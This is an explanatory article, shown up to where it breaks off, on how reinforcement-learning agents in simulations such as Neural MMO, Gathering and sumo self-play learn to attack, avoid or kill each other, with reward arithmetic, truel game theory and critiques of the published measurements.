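# Combat, predation and the elimination of opponents by learning agents in survival and fighting simulations

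## How simulated agents come to fight

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, several programs share a simulated world and learn by trial and error how to act in it. Many of these worlds let one program shoot, freeze, knock over or kill another. The designers usually supply rules and a score without deciding whether the programs will fight, and the programs find out during training whether attacking raises their score. In some worlds it does, and they learn to kill efficiently. In other worlds, or in the same world with one numerical setting changed, they spread out and mostly leave each other alone.

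### Learning from reward

An *agent* is a program that acts in a simulated world. At each time step it observes the world, often only the part near it, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, describes the core idea as rewarding or punishing behaviour so that the agent repeats or drops it. Training runs through many *episodes*, each lasting from a fresh start of the world to an end or a reset.

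Strictly, the quantity that training pushes up is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 25 steps away keeps about 78% of its weight, and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37%. If an agent's only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive, living forever is worth 100. Roughly half of that comes from the next 70 steps, so an immediate threat matters far more than a later famine.

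Discounting matters for fighting because the benefit of an attack often comes late. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on Gathering, an apple-picking game in which two hits from a beam temporarily remove a rival. Agents with a discount factor closer to 1 used the beam more readily. The researchers think this is likely because a hit earns no reward itself, and the benefit comes over the following steps, when the agent can collect apples that the rival is not there to take.

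### How a stray shot becomes a habit

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) describe a related game in which a group of agents shares a map of apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but once the agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there until the next episode. Each agent has a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change the reward of either the shooter or the target.

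Both of these studies used a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, and some of the time it picks at random, because an agent that never experiments cannot find out that an untried action is good. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

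The agent adds the discounted value of the new situation $s'$ to the reward it just received, then moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that total.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent is next to a few scarce apples with a rival close by. It estimates the value of walking to the nearest apple at 5.2 and of firing at 5.0. It fires at random and hits the rival. The hit earns no reward, but the new situation, with the same apples and no rival, already has an estimated value of 8, because the agent has learned from earlier play how much it collects when alone. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for firing rises from 5.0 to about 5.29. This is now above the estimate for walking, so next time the agent chooses to fire. If the shots mostly miss, or if there are so many apples that the rival's absence makes no difference, the estimate falls again and the agent stops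 choosing to fire.

Training followed a similar course, though not at first. For roughly the first 900 episodes apples were plentiful, the beam brought no benefit, and the agents learned not to use it. They also became so good at harvesting that they began to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned that removing a competitor helps when apples are very scarce. They then learned to fire at progressively higher levels of abundance. The habit may have spread partly because neural networks tend to give similar estimates for similar situations, but Perolat and colleagues did not test that.

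On this account, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. It can learn to fight without knowing what a rival is or wishing it harm.

### Opponents that learn too

The other agents in the environment, however, are also learning. As one agent gets better at aiming, others get practice at dodging, and a policy that used to work stops working. Researchers often exploit this through *self-play*, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that its opponents are always about the right strength.

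Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, found that training against randomly chosen past versions of an opponent worked better than training against only the newest version. When agents met only the newest version, one side could pull ahead early and the other never recovered. In sumo matches between simulated humanoids, policies trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of their games against policies from the other training schemes, while those trained against versions from the more recent half of the opponent's history won 63%.

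Another remedy is to train a pool of different policies at once. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents side by side, matched them with players of similar skill, and periodically replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. The training population was 30 policies, but each match had only four players. How crowded a world is depends on its *population size*, the number of agents alive in it at the same time.

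### Four kinds of world

Survival worlds are the simulations closest to nature. Agents must find food and water or die, and other agents are competitors, threats and sometimes a source of supplies. The best known is *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), which is modelled on massively multiplayer online games and gives an agent a reward of 1 for each time step it stays alive. Foraging games like Gathering are similar but smaller, and their agents do not starve. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering as a test game, and describes a choice between sharing the apples and attacking other agents to monopolise them, which takes time and reduces total welfare.

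Many-agent grid simulations keep the rules simple (move, turn, attack) so that they can include very large numbers of agents. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform that can hold up to a million agents on one graphics-card server, and demonstrates it with predators chasing prey, foragers killing for food, and two armies of hundreds of agents each.

Physical duels involve only two agents, each with a simulated body. The policy sets the forces at the joints, 17 of them in the humanoid that Bansal and colleagues used, and has to learn to stand before it can learn to push. In sumo, the standard example, a fighter wins by knocking the other to the ground or forcing it out of the ring. There is no built-in attack action, so an agent attacks with whatever limb movements topple its opponent. Different training runs produced different techniques, including headbutting.

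Team shooting games add allies and an objective other than combat. Jaderberg and colleagues studied capture-the-flag matches in a modified version of *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can shoot ("tag") opponents, but a team could in principle win without doing so.

### What can happen to an opponent

Papers in this field use "kill", "tag", "eliminate" and "defeat" rather loosely, and the differences matter for what agents learn.

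Some simulations remove a defeated agent permanently and others only temporarily. In Neural MMO, an agent whose health reaches zero dies and earns no further reward. The server adds new agents whenever the number alive falls below a cap, so a different agent soon takes its place. In the commons game, the victim loses 25 steps of apple-picking, and in capture-the-flag it is delayed and sent back to base. In both games, the attacker benefits only until the same rival returns.

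Disabling leaves the opponent in the world but unable to act. One of the three attacks in Neural MMO does a single point of damage and freezes the target for two steps. Suarez and colleagues note that this is as useful to an agent that wants to run away as to one that wants to close in and kill. The predators in MAgent learned to surround their prey and lock it in, which let them collect reward at every step and earned more reward than a single strike. Whether a move only disables an opponent also depends on the rules. Ant-like agents in a race learned to topple each other with their legs, which slows the opponent down, but toppling an opponent in sumo ends the match.

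Avoidance means moving or foraging so as not to meet opponents. Agents learn it in response to others, just as they learn to attack. In Neural MMO, agents covered more of the map as their number rose. Humanoids in the race mostly kept clear of each other and ran for the goal. One sumo agent learned to use avoidance within a fight, stepping aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

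### Where the reward for fighting comes from

In some simulations, the designers reward attacking directly. MAgent's predators gain reward for attacking prey, and the prey lose reward when hit. Agents trained this way attack, as expected, so the interesting question is how they do it.

In other simulations the reward is for something else, and agents learn to attack only if it helps them get that reward. Such aggression is called *instrumental*. In Gathering, for example, tagging brings no reward, so competition over apples is the only possible motive for it, as Leibo and colleagues point out. In Neural MMO agents are rewarded for staying alive, but the rules favour combat because each point of damage transfers a point of food and a point of water from victim to attacker. These transferred resources, or *loot*, are not reward, but they lengthen the attacker's life and so lead to reward later.

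Agents rewarded only for winning still have to fight. In a sumo match, the winner gets +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both get −1,000 for a draw, so two agents that stayed apart would each score as badly as if they had lost.

The two sources also mix in practice, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long match is hard to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents learned nothing from plain self-play when the only reward was the match result. Researchers usually add *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for intermediate events. The standard points of *Quake III Arena* include 1 for tagging an opponent, 2 if that opponent is carrying the flag, and 6 for capturing a flag. An agent trained on those points has two reasons to shoot, since tagging opponents earns points directly and also helps it win the match. Early in training, the sumo agents earned extra reward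 for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring, but none for hitting an opponent, and they received a small penalty for hard impacts. This shaping faded to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

### Measuring the fighting

The simplest measure is the attack rate, how often an agent attacks per unit of time. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of beam shots by the time both agents were in play, which makes sense because an agent has no one to shoot while its rival is out. The rate includes misses and accidental shots. At the end of training, their agents still took one action in ten at random from a set of eight, so a policy that never chose to fire would still fire about a dozen times in a 1,000-step episode. The 2019 version of Neural MMO has three attacks and apparently no option to hold fire, so a count of chosen attacks would be of very little use there. The relevant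 measure in that case is how often an agent comes within range.

Kills per episode and damage dealt measure results instead of attempts. Both grow with the number of agents and the length of the episode, so fair comparisons must divide by both. They also depend on skill as well as willingness to attack. The capture-the-flag agents succeeded in 80% of their tag attempts, compared with 48% for human players, so they would score more tags even if they fired no more often. Perolat and colleagues measured "peace" as the average number of agents not in time-out. With twelve agents, a value of 9 means that three are in time-out on average. Doubling the length of the time-out would lower this average even if the agents fired no extra shots.

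The share of deaths caused by other agents is probably the most informative figure for survival worlds. An agent in Neural MMO can starve, die of thirst, walk into lava or be killed in an attack, and only deaths from attacks count as combat.

Average lifespan can hide killing among agents. If ten agents all starve at step 500, their average lifespan is 500. The average is the same if five of them kill the other five at step 100 and live on what they gain until step 900. Suarez and colleagues also warn that mean lifetime is not comparable across experiments, because it depends on how many competitors an agent has and how good they are. Average reward has the same weakness. In the last phase of the commons game, the agents shot each other more and more, yet the average harvest rose to slightly above its original level, because some agents were always in time-out and the apples had a chance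 to recover.

A low kill count can also be misleading, since it might mean either that agents are harmless or that each is dangerous enough to keep the others away. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made close combat in Neural MMO so strong that whoever strikes first wins, and agents learned to keep their distance. One way to tell which explanation is right is to examine the policy directly. The researchers placed an imaginary second agent at each position around a trained one and recorded how the trained agent's estimate of its future reward changed. After a few minutes of training, maps of these changes already showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance.

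## When attacking a rival pays

Whether an agent in Neural MMO gains more by approaching a rival or keeping its distance depends on three settings in the rules: how much a hit takes from the victim, how far an attack reaches, and how soon the agent would starve without attacking.

### Combat and foraging in the 2019 Neural MMO

In the version Suarez and colleagues released in 2019, an agent starts with 10 health, 32 food and 32 water. Food and water each fall by 1 per time step, or *tick*, and an agent that runs out of either starts to lose health. An agent gains 5 food by stepping onto a forest tile, which stays bare until the food slowly regrows. It refills its water by standing next to a water tile. Water tiles never run out, so agents compete mainly for food.

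On each tick an agent makes one move and one attack. For each point of damage, it gains one food and one water from the victim. The last two columns of the table follow from the rules by simple arithmetic.

| Attack | Range (tiles) | Damage | Hits to kill from full health | Attacker's food and water after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 | 10 | 1 | +9 each |
| Ranged | 2 | 2 | 5 | +1 each |
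| Mage | 3 | 1, and the target cannot move for two ticks | 10 | no change |

A melee hit on a healthy agent kills it and yields as much food as two forest tiles, plus 10 water. A mage attacker that hits on every tick takes exactly as much as it consumes, so it can live off its victim until the victim's supplies run out. The freeze lasts for about two moves, long enough for the attacker to move from three tiles away to one.

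In this game, an agent chooses its style of attack but not its target, because a fixed rule directs the attack at the agent with the lowest health. It also has no option to withhold an attack, so it can avoid attacking only by staying out of range.

These numbers and the calculations below use the 2019 rules, which later versions of the game changed. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which agents start with only 10 food and 10 water, and accuracy and damage depend on skills that agents build through use. The Neural MMO release notes list a fix in v1.4 for a bug that let agents make melee attacks from farther away than intended. If the bug already existed in 2019, agents then had a longer melee reach than the table shows. From v1.5 on, agents drop their equipment when they die, so a kill can provide armour as well as food. Version 2.0 is a near-complete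 rewrite.

### The attack condition

With a reward of 1 per tick and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lives for $T$ more ticks collects

$$V(T) = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{T-1} = 100\,(1 - 0.99^{T})$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent dies in the attack, and $r$ the probability that the rival kills it if it holds back. Attacking pays when

$$(1-q)\,V_{\text{loot}} > (1-r)\,V_{\text{no loot}}$$

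or, solved for the risk of the attack,

$$q < 1 - (1-r)\,\frac{V_{\text{no loot}}}{V_{\text{loot}}}$$

Suppose an agent has 50 ticks left to live and the loot from a kill would extend this to 60. Then $V(50)$ is 39.5 and $V(60)$ is 45.3. If the rival is harmless ($r = 0$), attacking is worthwhile as long as the agent's risk of dying in the attack is below about 13%. If the rival has a 10% chance of killing the agent when left alone ($r = 0.1$), the limit rises to about 21%.

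This is an illustration, not a measurement from the game. It assumes that a kill gives the attacker exactly ten ticks, which is true only if the victim has ten food and ten water to lose and the attacker has room for them. It also assumes that a failed attacker always dies. In the real game, an attacker might land one ranged hit, take a little food and leave, which would make the attack less risky than it is in the formula.

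Still, the formula shows two effects that are not obvious from the rules. The acceptable risk depends heavily on hunger. With $r = 0$, an agent with ten ticks left should accept a risk of up to 47% to gain ten more. For the same loot, the limit for an agent with 200 ticks left is about 1.5%. Nearby food also makes the loot less valuable, because an agent that can safely reach two forest tiles and some water can get the same ten ticks without a fight.

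Discounting also lowers the maximum risk an agent will accept, because the extra ticks come at the end of its life. Without discounting, the agent with 50 ticks left would accept a risk of about 17% instead of 13%. That fits Leibo and colleagues' finding that agents with a discount factor closer to 1 fired more often.

The formula also helps to explain why very strong melee attacks can keep agents apart. If the first hit decides the fight and two agents are equally likely to land it, then $q$ is 50%. In the example, such a fight is worth starting only if $r$ is above about 43%, which means the rival would probably come after the agent anyway and win almost as often. Once two agents are on neighbouring tiles, holding back has no benefit, because one hit from the rival is fatal and striking first removes the danger. The important decision is therefore the earlier one of whether to let a rival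 get close.

At that point the agent can also leave. Suppose leaving uses up five ticks' worth of food but makes it safe. The expected value of leaving is then $V(45)$, or 36.4, compared with 35.5 for staying put at a 10% risk of death. An attack now has to be worth more than 36.4, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 21% to about 20%. The option to leave matters much more when the rival is more dangerous. At $r = 40\%$, an agent that cannot leave should attack at any risk up to 48%, while one that can leave for the same amount of food should attack only at risks up to about 20%.

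The 2019 agents learned by a *policy gradient* method, which makes an action more likely when the return after it is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. Over many lives, this pushes the policy towards whichever side of the inequality gives the higher average return, without any agent calculating the inequality. Suarez and colleagues report that agents came to value suitable fighting distances and angles of approach, which are the kinds of factors that determine $q$ and $r$.

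### Loot, safety and less competition

The condition includes two reasons to attack. Loot raises the value of surviving, and killing a dangerous rival removes the risk $r$. A third reason is that killing a rival reduces competition for food. Suarez and colleagues cite the first and third reasons when they describe the choice in v1.3: foraging passively is safer, while attacking neighbours lets an agent steal their resources and reduces competition.

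The attacker gets all the loot. Eliminating the victim also makes the attacker safer, along with anyone else the victim would have attacked, and reduces competition for everyone who eats from the same supply, whether or not they took part in the fight.

If $N$ agents share a food supply equally, each gets $1/N$ of it. After one dies, each survivor gets $1/(N-1)$, so its share has grown by $1/(N-1)$ of its previous size. If an agent has 50 ticks left to live and that time grows in proportion to its share of the food, which is a rather generous assumption, killing a rival gains it $50/(N-1)$ ticks, leaving out loot and danger.

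| Agents sharing the food | Rise in each survivor's share | Ticks left after the kill | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 38% |
| 16 | 6.7% | 53.3 | 4.8% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 50.4 | 0.6% |

When only two agents compete, the one that kills its rival gets everything they were competing for. Neural MMO allows up to 128 agents to be alive at once, and in a population that size the killer takes all the risk while 126 bystanders gain exactly as much as it does. Each agent would be better off if another did the killing. The benefit of having one fewer competitor is then too small to explain much fighting, and agents in a crowd need some other reason to attack, such as loot.

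However, $N$ should include only the agents that eat from the same patch. Two agents that share an isolated stand of forest belong in the first row of the table even if 126 others live elsewhere on the map. Suarez and colleagues also note that strong fighters can take control of a resource-rich area and keep others out. An agent that can do this gets most of the food its victim would have eaten, instead of sharing it. The calculation also assumes that the victim's place stays empty, but in Neural MMO another agent soon fills it.

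Fighting in v1.3 also benefits an agent by raising its combat skills, which gives it more damage, better accuracy and more health in later fights. An attack that gains almost no net food might therefore still benefit the agent over a long life.

### Duels with a third party

Bystanders can take a share of the food, but they can also attack the winner or become the next threat. LitCharts' study guide to *The Selfish Gene* summarises an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which an animal has two rivals, B and C, and meets B first. If it kills B, it has used energy and still has to deal with C, whereas if it spares B, B may fight C.

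Game theorists study this situation as the *truel*, a duel between three people. The economist Martin Shubik coined the word in the 1960s. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyze a version in which a randomly chosen player picks a target and eliminates it with a fixed probability, repeating until one player is left. In their example, A never misses, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time.

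A player that hits its target then duels the other opponent. Under these rules, a player's chance of winning a duel is its own hit rate divided by the sum of the two hit rates. A would beat C with probability 1/1.5, or 67%, but would beat B with probability 1/1.8, or 56%. So A should aim at B first. By the same reasoning, B and C should both aim at A.

That leaves two players shooting at A and one at B. The probability that A falls first is 1.3/2.3, or 57%, and B then faces C. Otherwise B falls first and A faces C. The final chances of survival are 29.0% for A, 34.8% for B and 36.2% for C, so the worst shot is the most likely to survive and the best shot the least likely. None of the three can improve its chances by changing only its own target, so these choices form a *Nash equilibrium*. The order reverses only because the players choose their targets. If they all picked targets at random,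 their chances would follow their hit rates, at 43.5%, 34.8% and 21.7%.

The best shot does worse when there are more players, because everyone else aims at it. When Amengual and Toral simulated four players with random hit rates, the best shots tended to go out first, and the most common winners hit only about 45% of the time. With as many as 50 players, the typical winner was weaker still. But with three players firing in random order, the best shot is the favourite over a wider range of hit rates than either of the others.

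Distance between players can also help the stronger ones. In another simulation by Amengual and Toral, 2,500 players from three groups were placed on a grid, where each could fight only neighbours from other groups. In an example run, the group of perfect shots won after starting with 30% of the players. Most three-way fights happened early, and as the grid emptied, more and more encounters were duels, which favour the better shot.

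Neural MMO is closer to this grid than to a duel among three people, and its 2019 targeting rule also prevented agents from choosing to shoot the strongest. In v1.3, agents choose whom to attack, so they could in principle learn to gang up on a strong fighter, but they would have to recognise one. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, point out that players who don't know how well the others shoot may fire at random, and that when everyone does so, the weak lose their advantage.

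### Holding fire

The weakest player sometimes does best by missing on purpose. *Three Way Duel*, a worked logic puzzle, has players with hit rates of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 who take turns, starting with the weakest. If the weakest deliberately misses, the middle player shoots at the strongest, who would otherwise kill it on the next turn. Half the time the middle player hits, and the weakest then shoots first in a duel with it, which the weakest wins 40% of the time. The other half of the time, the strongest survives and kills the middle player, leaving the weakest one shot at the strongest, with a 25% chance of hitting. Overall, the weakest wins 32.5% of the time.

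If the weakest player aims at the player who never misses, it wins only 29.4% of the time. A hit removes the most dangerous opponent, but the middle player then shoots first in the duel. Aiming at the middle player lowers the figure to 24.4%, because after a hit the perfect shot is certain to kill the weakest player on the next turn. Holding fire does not make the weakest player the favourite here, since the perfect shot wins 37.5% of the time, but it can at other hit rates. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million truels for each of many combinations of hit rates, always with one perfect shot, and found that the weakest player was the favourite over a much wider range when it fired into the air.

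This trick works largely because players take turns, and Neural MMO has no close equivalent. But the weakest player's advantage does not depend on turns. Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, had all three players fire at once and found that in many cases the worst shot still had the best chance of survival. The players in that analysis care only about their own survival.

If the three players care only about their own survival and may miss on purpose, they seem to have no reason to shoot. The computer scientist Donald Knuth observed that a player who passes gives an opponent no survival reason to shoot back, and *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) makes the same point about two players. When all three expect the others to keep passing, everyone survives and no one can do better by firing.

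A slight preference for fewer opponents is enough to end this peace. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assume that players never miss and want first to survive, then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. Holding fire is not an equilibrium for the group in any of the truels they study. When all players fire at once, mutual restraint can be stable, but only if they can make an enforceable agreement.

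Neural MMO rewards agents only for their own survival, which is also all that Kilgour's players care about. But agents must eat to survive, and a rival's death provides ten food and ten water immediately and perhaps a larger share of the forest later. Agents therefore benefit from having fewer opponents, even though the reward doesn't count opponents. The 2019 agents also have no way to make an agreement, since they can only move and attack on each tick.

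## Population size and keeping apart in Neural MMO

When more agents share a world, each has more neighbours to rob and more competitors for the same forest, so crowding could lead them to fight or to keep apart. Agents in the 2019 Neural MMO experiments used more of the map when more of them were alive, which suggests that crowding led them to keep apart. The experiments are weaker evidence about fighting than they first appear, because the paper contains maps and tournament results but no kill rates.

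### Tournaments between separately trained groups

Suarez and colleagues ran each experiment in 100 worlds. Each world had a cap on the number of living agents, and new ones entered at the edge of the map. The server assigned every new agent at random to a *species*, a group whose members all use the same neural network. Different species have the same network design but learn separately. (The Neural MMO papers call a species a "population", so the number of populations there means the number of species, not the number of agents.)

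The researchers trained agents in four settings: one species with a cap of 16 agents, two with a cap of 32, four with a cap of 64, and eight with a cap of 128. Lifetimes from different settings aren't comparable, so the researchers put agents from different settings into the same world, as operators of online games do when they merge two servers. Agents from the larger settings consistently outlived those from the smaller ones, even when the researchers varied the number of agents in the merged world.

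The larger settings evidently trained better survivors, but crowding may not have been the reason. Every setting had 16 agents per species, so the population cap and the number of species rose together. Agents in the smallest setting met only copies of themselves until the tournament and may have learned habits that work only against copies, while agents in the largest setting trained among seven other species. That difference might be enough to explain the ranking. Training one species with a cap of 128, and eight species with a cap of 16, would separate the two explanations, but the tournaments included agents from neither setup.

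In another tournament, this time with combat on, every group that had trained with combat beat every group that had trained only to forage. Nothing had attacked the foragers during training, so they had no reason to learn to stay out of range. The agents trained with combat had therefore learned something useful from it, but that could have been attacking, dodging or both.

### Coverage of the map

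Suarez and colleagues also varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a single map, and shaded each tile by how often agents visited it. Larger populations covered more of the map. The researchers compare this to animals spreading out to avoid conflict, and argue that agents learn to explore only because others are present.

Coverage is a poor measure of this, because it can rise even when no agent has changed its behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of visiting some remote tile during the period the map records. The chance that at least one agent visits it is 28% with 16 agents and 92% with 128, so the map looks much fuller with the larger population. The distance each agent travels would be a better measure.

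The number of species affected where agents went. A single species tended to follow one long route into the map, while eight species took many shorter routes and settled in different regions. The researchers argue that an agent can't out-compete members of its own species, because they share a policy and any improvement reaches all of them at once. A species therefore tends to look for an area away from other species with enough food for all its members. The researchers add that this requires a large map with plenty of resources.

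This is not loyalty to the species, since nothing in the score discourages an agent from killing another that shares its network.

The separation could also arise without avoidance. Eight networks that start from different random weights may well settle on different routes even if they never meet. One could check this by training eight species in eight separate worlds and seeing whether their maps overlap more than those of species that shared a world. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 paper describes such a check. Having more species also left each network with a smaller batch of experience to learn from. Smaller batches make learning noisier, which might itself lead to shorter and more scattered routes.

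In the 2020 paper, Suarez and colleagues extended the comparison to 32 species. Specialisation was visible at eight species, but they describe the exploration strategies at 32 as "saturated", presumably because the map had no unused routes left. If the cap was still 128, each of the 32 species would also have had only about four living members. These experiments used an earlier version of the game than v1.3, so they add to the 2019 result but don't test it under the newer rules.

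### How agents value a neighbour

Coverage maps show where agents went but not why. The test with an imaginary neighbour, which produced the bull's-eye pattern of avoidance early in training, comes closer to an answer. The researchers mapped the agent's *value estimate*, its prediction of future reward, for each position of the neighbour:

$$M(x,y) = V(o_{x,y})$$

where $o_{x,y}$ is the agent's observation with the neighbour at position $(x,y)$, and $V$ is the value estimate.

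Differences between the value estimates on the map can be converted into ticks of life. At a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate of 39.5 corresponds to 50 more ticks and an estimate of 29.7 to 35 more. If moving the neighbour from the far corner to the next tile lowered the estimate from 39.5 to 29.7, the agent would in effect be predicting that it will live 15 fewer ticks with a neighbour that close.

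The bull's-eye means the estimate depended mainly on the neighbour's distance and hardly on its direction. Suarez and colleagues connect this early pattern with better foraging, and found that agents responded to their neighbours in the foraging-only game as well as the one with combat. A neighbour that can't attack is still a disadvantage, since it may eat the nearest food.

As agents learned to fight, attack range began to matter too. In an experimental version that let agents choose their targets, the maps developed a central square that matched the tiles within combat range. Agents that otherwise avoided each other also made opportunistic attacks at the edge of their range. This fits the game's rules, since a mage attack can freeze a rival that is still too far away to use melee.

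However, the value estimate is a prediction that helps to train the policy, and the policy chooses the agent's moves. A network might also predict a short life near neighbours because crowded places tend to have little food left, even if the neighbours do no harm. So the bull's-eye is good evidence that agents expected to do worse near others, but it doesn't establish that they expected to be attacked, or how far they went to keep away.

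### How much of the avoidance came from the rules

The researchers deliberately made the melee attack overpowered in the 2019 game, so contact was unusually dangerous. They also say that species separate cleanly only in an environment where interacting with other agents is unfavourable. Their experiments therefore can't show that crowding makes agents avoid each other in general. With weaker attacks, agents might have learned to gather where victims were plentiful.

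Even in a game where contact is dangerous, agents that get better at avoiding each other may not fight less. Suppose agents wander the map independently. In a full world with a cap of 128, each agent has 127 others to run into, compared with 15 in a full world with a cap of 16. On the same map, it will have about 8.5 times as many others within range on average. If agents in the larger population learn to avoid half of these contacts, each still has over four times as many as an agent in the smaller one. They would be better at keeping apart but also more likely to be in a fight. Checking for this requires data such as kill rates, since maps of where agents walked can't rule it out.

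### The same test without combat

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, repeated the population-size test with combat turned off. They trained agents for one day with population caps of 4, 32 and 256, and this time measured how far, in grid steps, the average agent got from its starting point.

| Cap during training | Average lifetime (ticks) | Average distance from start (tiles) |
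|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents from the smallest worlds foraged only near where they entered, while those from the larger worlds learned to forage across the whole map. Fear of attack can't explain the difference, since no agent could attack another. Competition for food is apparently enough to make agents spread out, and it may also account for much of the spreading seen in 2019.

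The researchers also put agents from small worlds into a more crowded one, where the agents overcrowded the area and starved. This suggests that agents have to learn to spread out, since being in a crowded world did not by itself make these agents do so.

Distance per agent avoids the problem with coverage, but it also depends on lifetime, because an agent that lives longer has more time to walk. From the smallest cap to the largest, average lifetime rose by a factor of 2.5 and distance by a factor of 2.0. In 2.5 times as many ticks, an agent that walked steadily away from its starting point would get 2.5 times as far, and one that wandered at random would get about 1.6 times as far. The measured increase lies between these, so longer lives might explain most of it.

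The amount of practice may also have played a part. A world with 256 agents produces far more experience per tick than a world with four, and all agents trained for one day. Suarez and colleagues report that learning was unstable in the small populations. Those agents may have stayed near their starting points because they had learned too little, rather than because they had too few competitors.

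### Kills in the later versions

The 2021 paper includes kill counts from other experiments, in which combat was on. Each evaluation filled a world with copies of one policy, which was either a neural network trained with combat or a hand-written script. The scripts search for food, attack neighbours that seem weaker and flee from stronger ones. The last column of the table divides kills by lifetime.

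| Agents with combat | Map and cap | Average lifetime (ticks) | Kills per life | Kills per 1,000 ticks lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 128 × 128, 256 agents | 52 | 1.00 | 19 |
| Learned | 1,024 × 1,024, 1,024 agents | 57 | 0.96 | 17 |
| Scripted | 128 × 128, 256 agents | 77 | 0.69 | 9.0 |
| Scripted | 1,024 × 1,024, 1,024 agents | 426 | 0.71 | 1.7 |

Every kill ends one life, so the average number of kills per life is roughly the share of deaths that other agents cause. The match is not exact, because one figure in the same set of results is 1.01 and a share cannot exceed 1. On that reading, other agents killed nearly all of the learned agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents in a crowd come to avoid each other. However, the 2021 game uses the later rules, with free choice of targets, combat skills and armour.

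The larger map had more agents but was much less crowded, with 1,024 tiles per agent instead of 64. The scripted agents got an average of 53 tiles from their starting points on the large map, compared with 15 on the small one, and killed each other less than a fifth as often per tick. The learned agents got only three tiles from their starting points on the large map and five on the small one, and their kill rate hardly changed. Extra space seems to reduce killing only when agents move into it. The scripted agents' kills per life were almost the same on both maps, so that measure would not have shown the drop in their kill rate.

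These numbers don't isolate the effect of population size. Map size changed along with the population cap, and the networks for the large map trained with longer episodes and smaller batches, and their training was less stable.

Transfer tests by Suarez and colleagues raise a doubt about the 2019 finding that larger settings train better survivors. Agents trained on the small map lived for 73 ticks when moved to the large one, longer than the 57 ticks of agents trained there. Agents trained on the large map lived for 35 ticks on the small one, compared with 52 for those trained on it. Each group faced copies of itself rather than the other group, so the comparison is less direct than the 2019 tournaments, and unstable training on large maps may explain the whole difference.

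Learning to fight also shortened the agents' lives. On the small map, learned foragers lived for 132 ticks among other foragers, compared with 52 for learned fighters among other fighters. During training, lifetimes first rose as agents learned to find food and then fell as they learned to attack. The 2019 tournament helps to explain why agents learn to fight anyway, because foragers do well among themselves but lose to agents that have trained with combat.

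The later versions add little on this question. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) introduced a log of events such as successful hits, which would make attacks easy to count, but it reports no such counts and uses 128 agents as the standard number. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) covers a competition that also placed 128 agents on every map, so it does not compare population sizes. *Meta MMO*, by the developer kywch (2024), is a successor made up of many small games. Its listed highlights include faster training and one policy that can play several of the games, but no test of population size.

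Nobody seems to have published a Neural MMO experiment that changes only the number of agents and counts their attacks. Such an experiment would keep the map, food supply, number of species and amount of practice per network the same. It would record how often agents come within range of each other and what share of deaths are kills, ideally with both strong and weak melee attacks.

Outside Neural MMO, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues counted attacks in worlds where agents' policies evolve by mutation (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Agents with vision attacked on about 1.1% of steps in the smallest of four worlds and 1.5% in the two largest, but the map grew with the population, so agents were about equally crowded in all four.

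## Scarcity and time out of play in controlled experiments

In most survival worlds, adding agents also leaves less food for each one, so it is hard to tell whether crowding or hunger changes their behaviour. Gathering, the apple-picking game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by always having two agents. The researchers varied how fast apples grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game.

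### Two settings in Gathering

Each apple is worth 1 point. A picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, and a tagged agent also returns after a fixed number of steps. Hits earn no points, so agents have no reason to fire unless a rival's absence gets them more apples.

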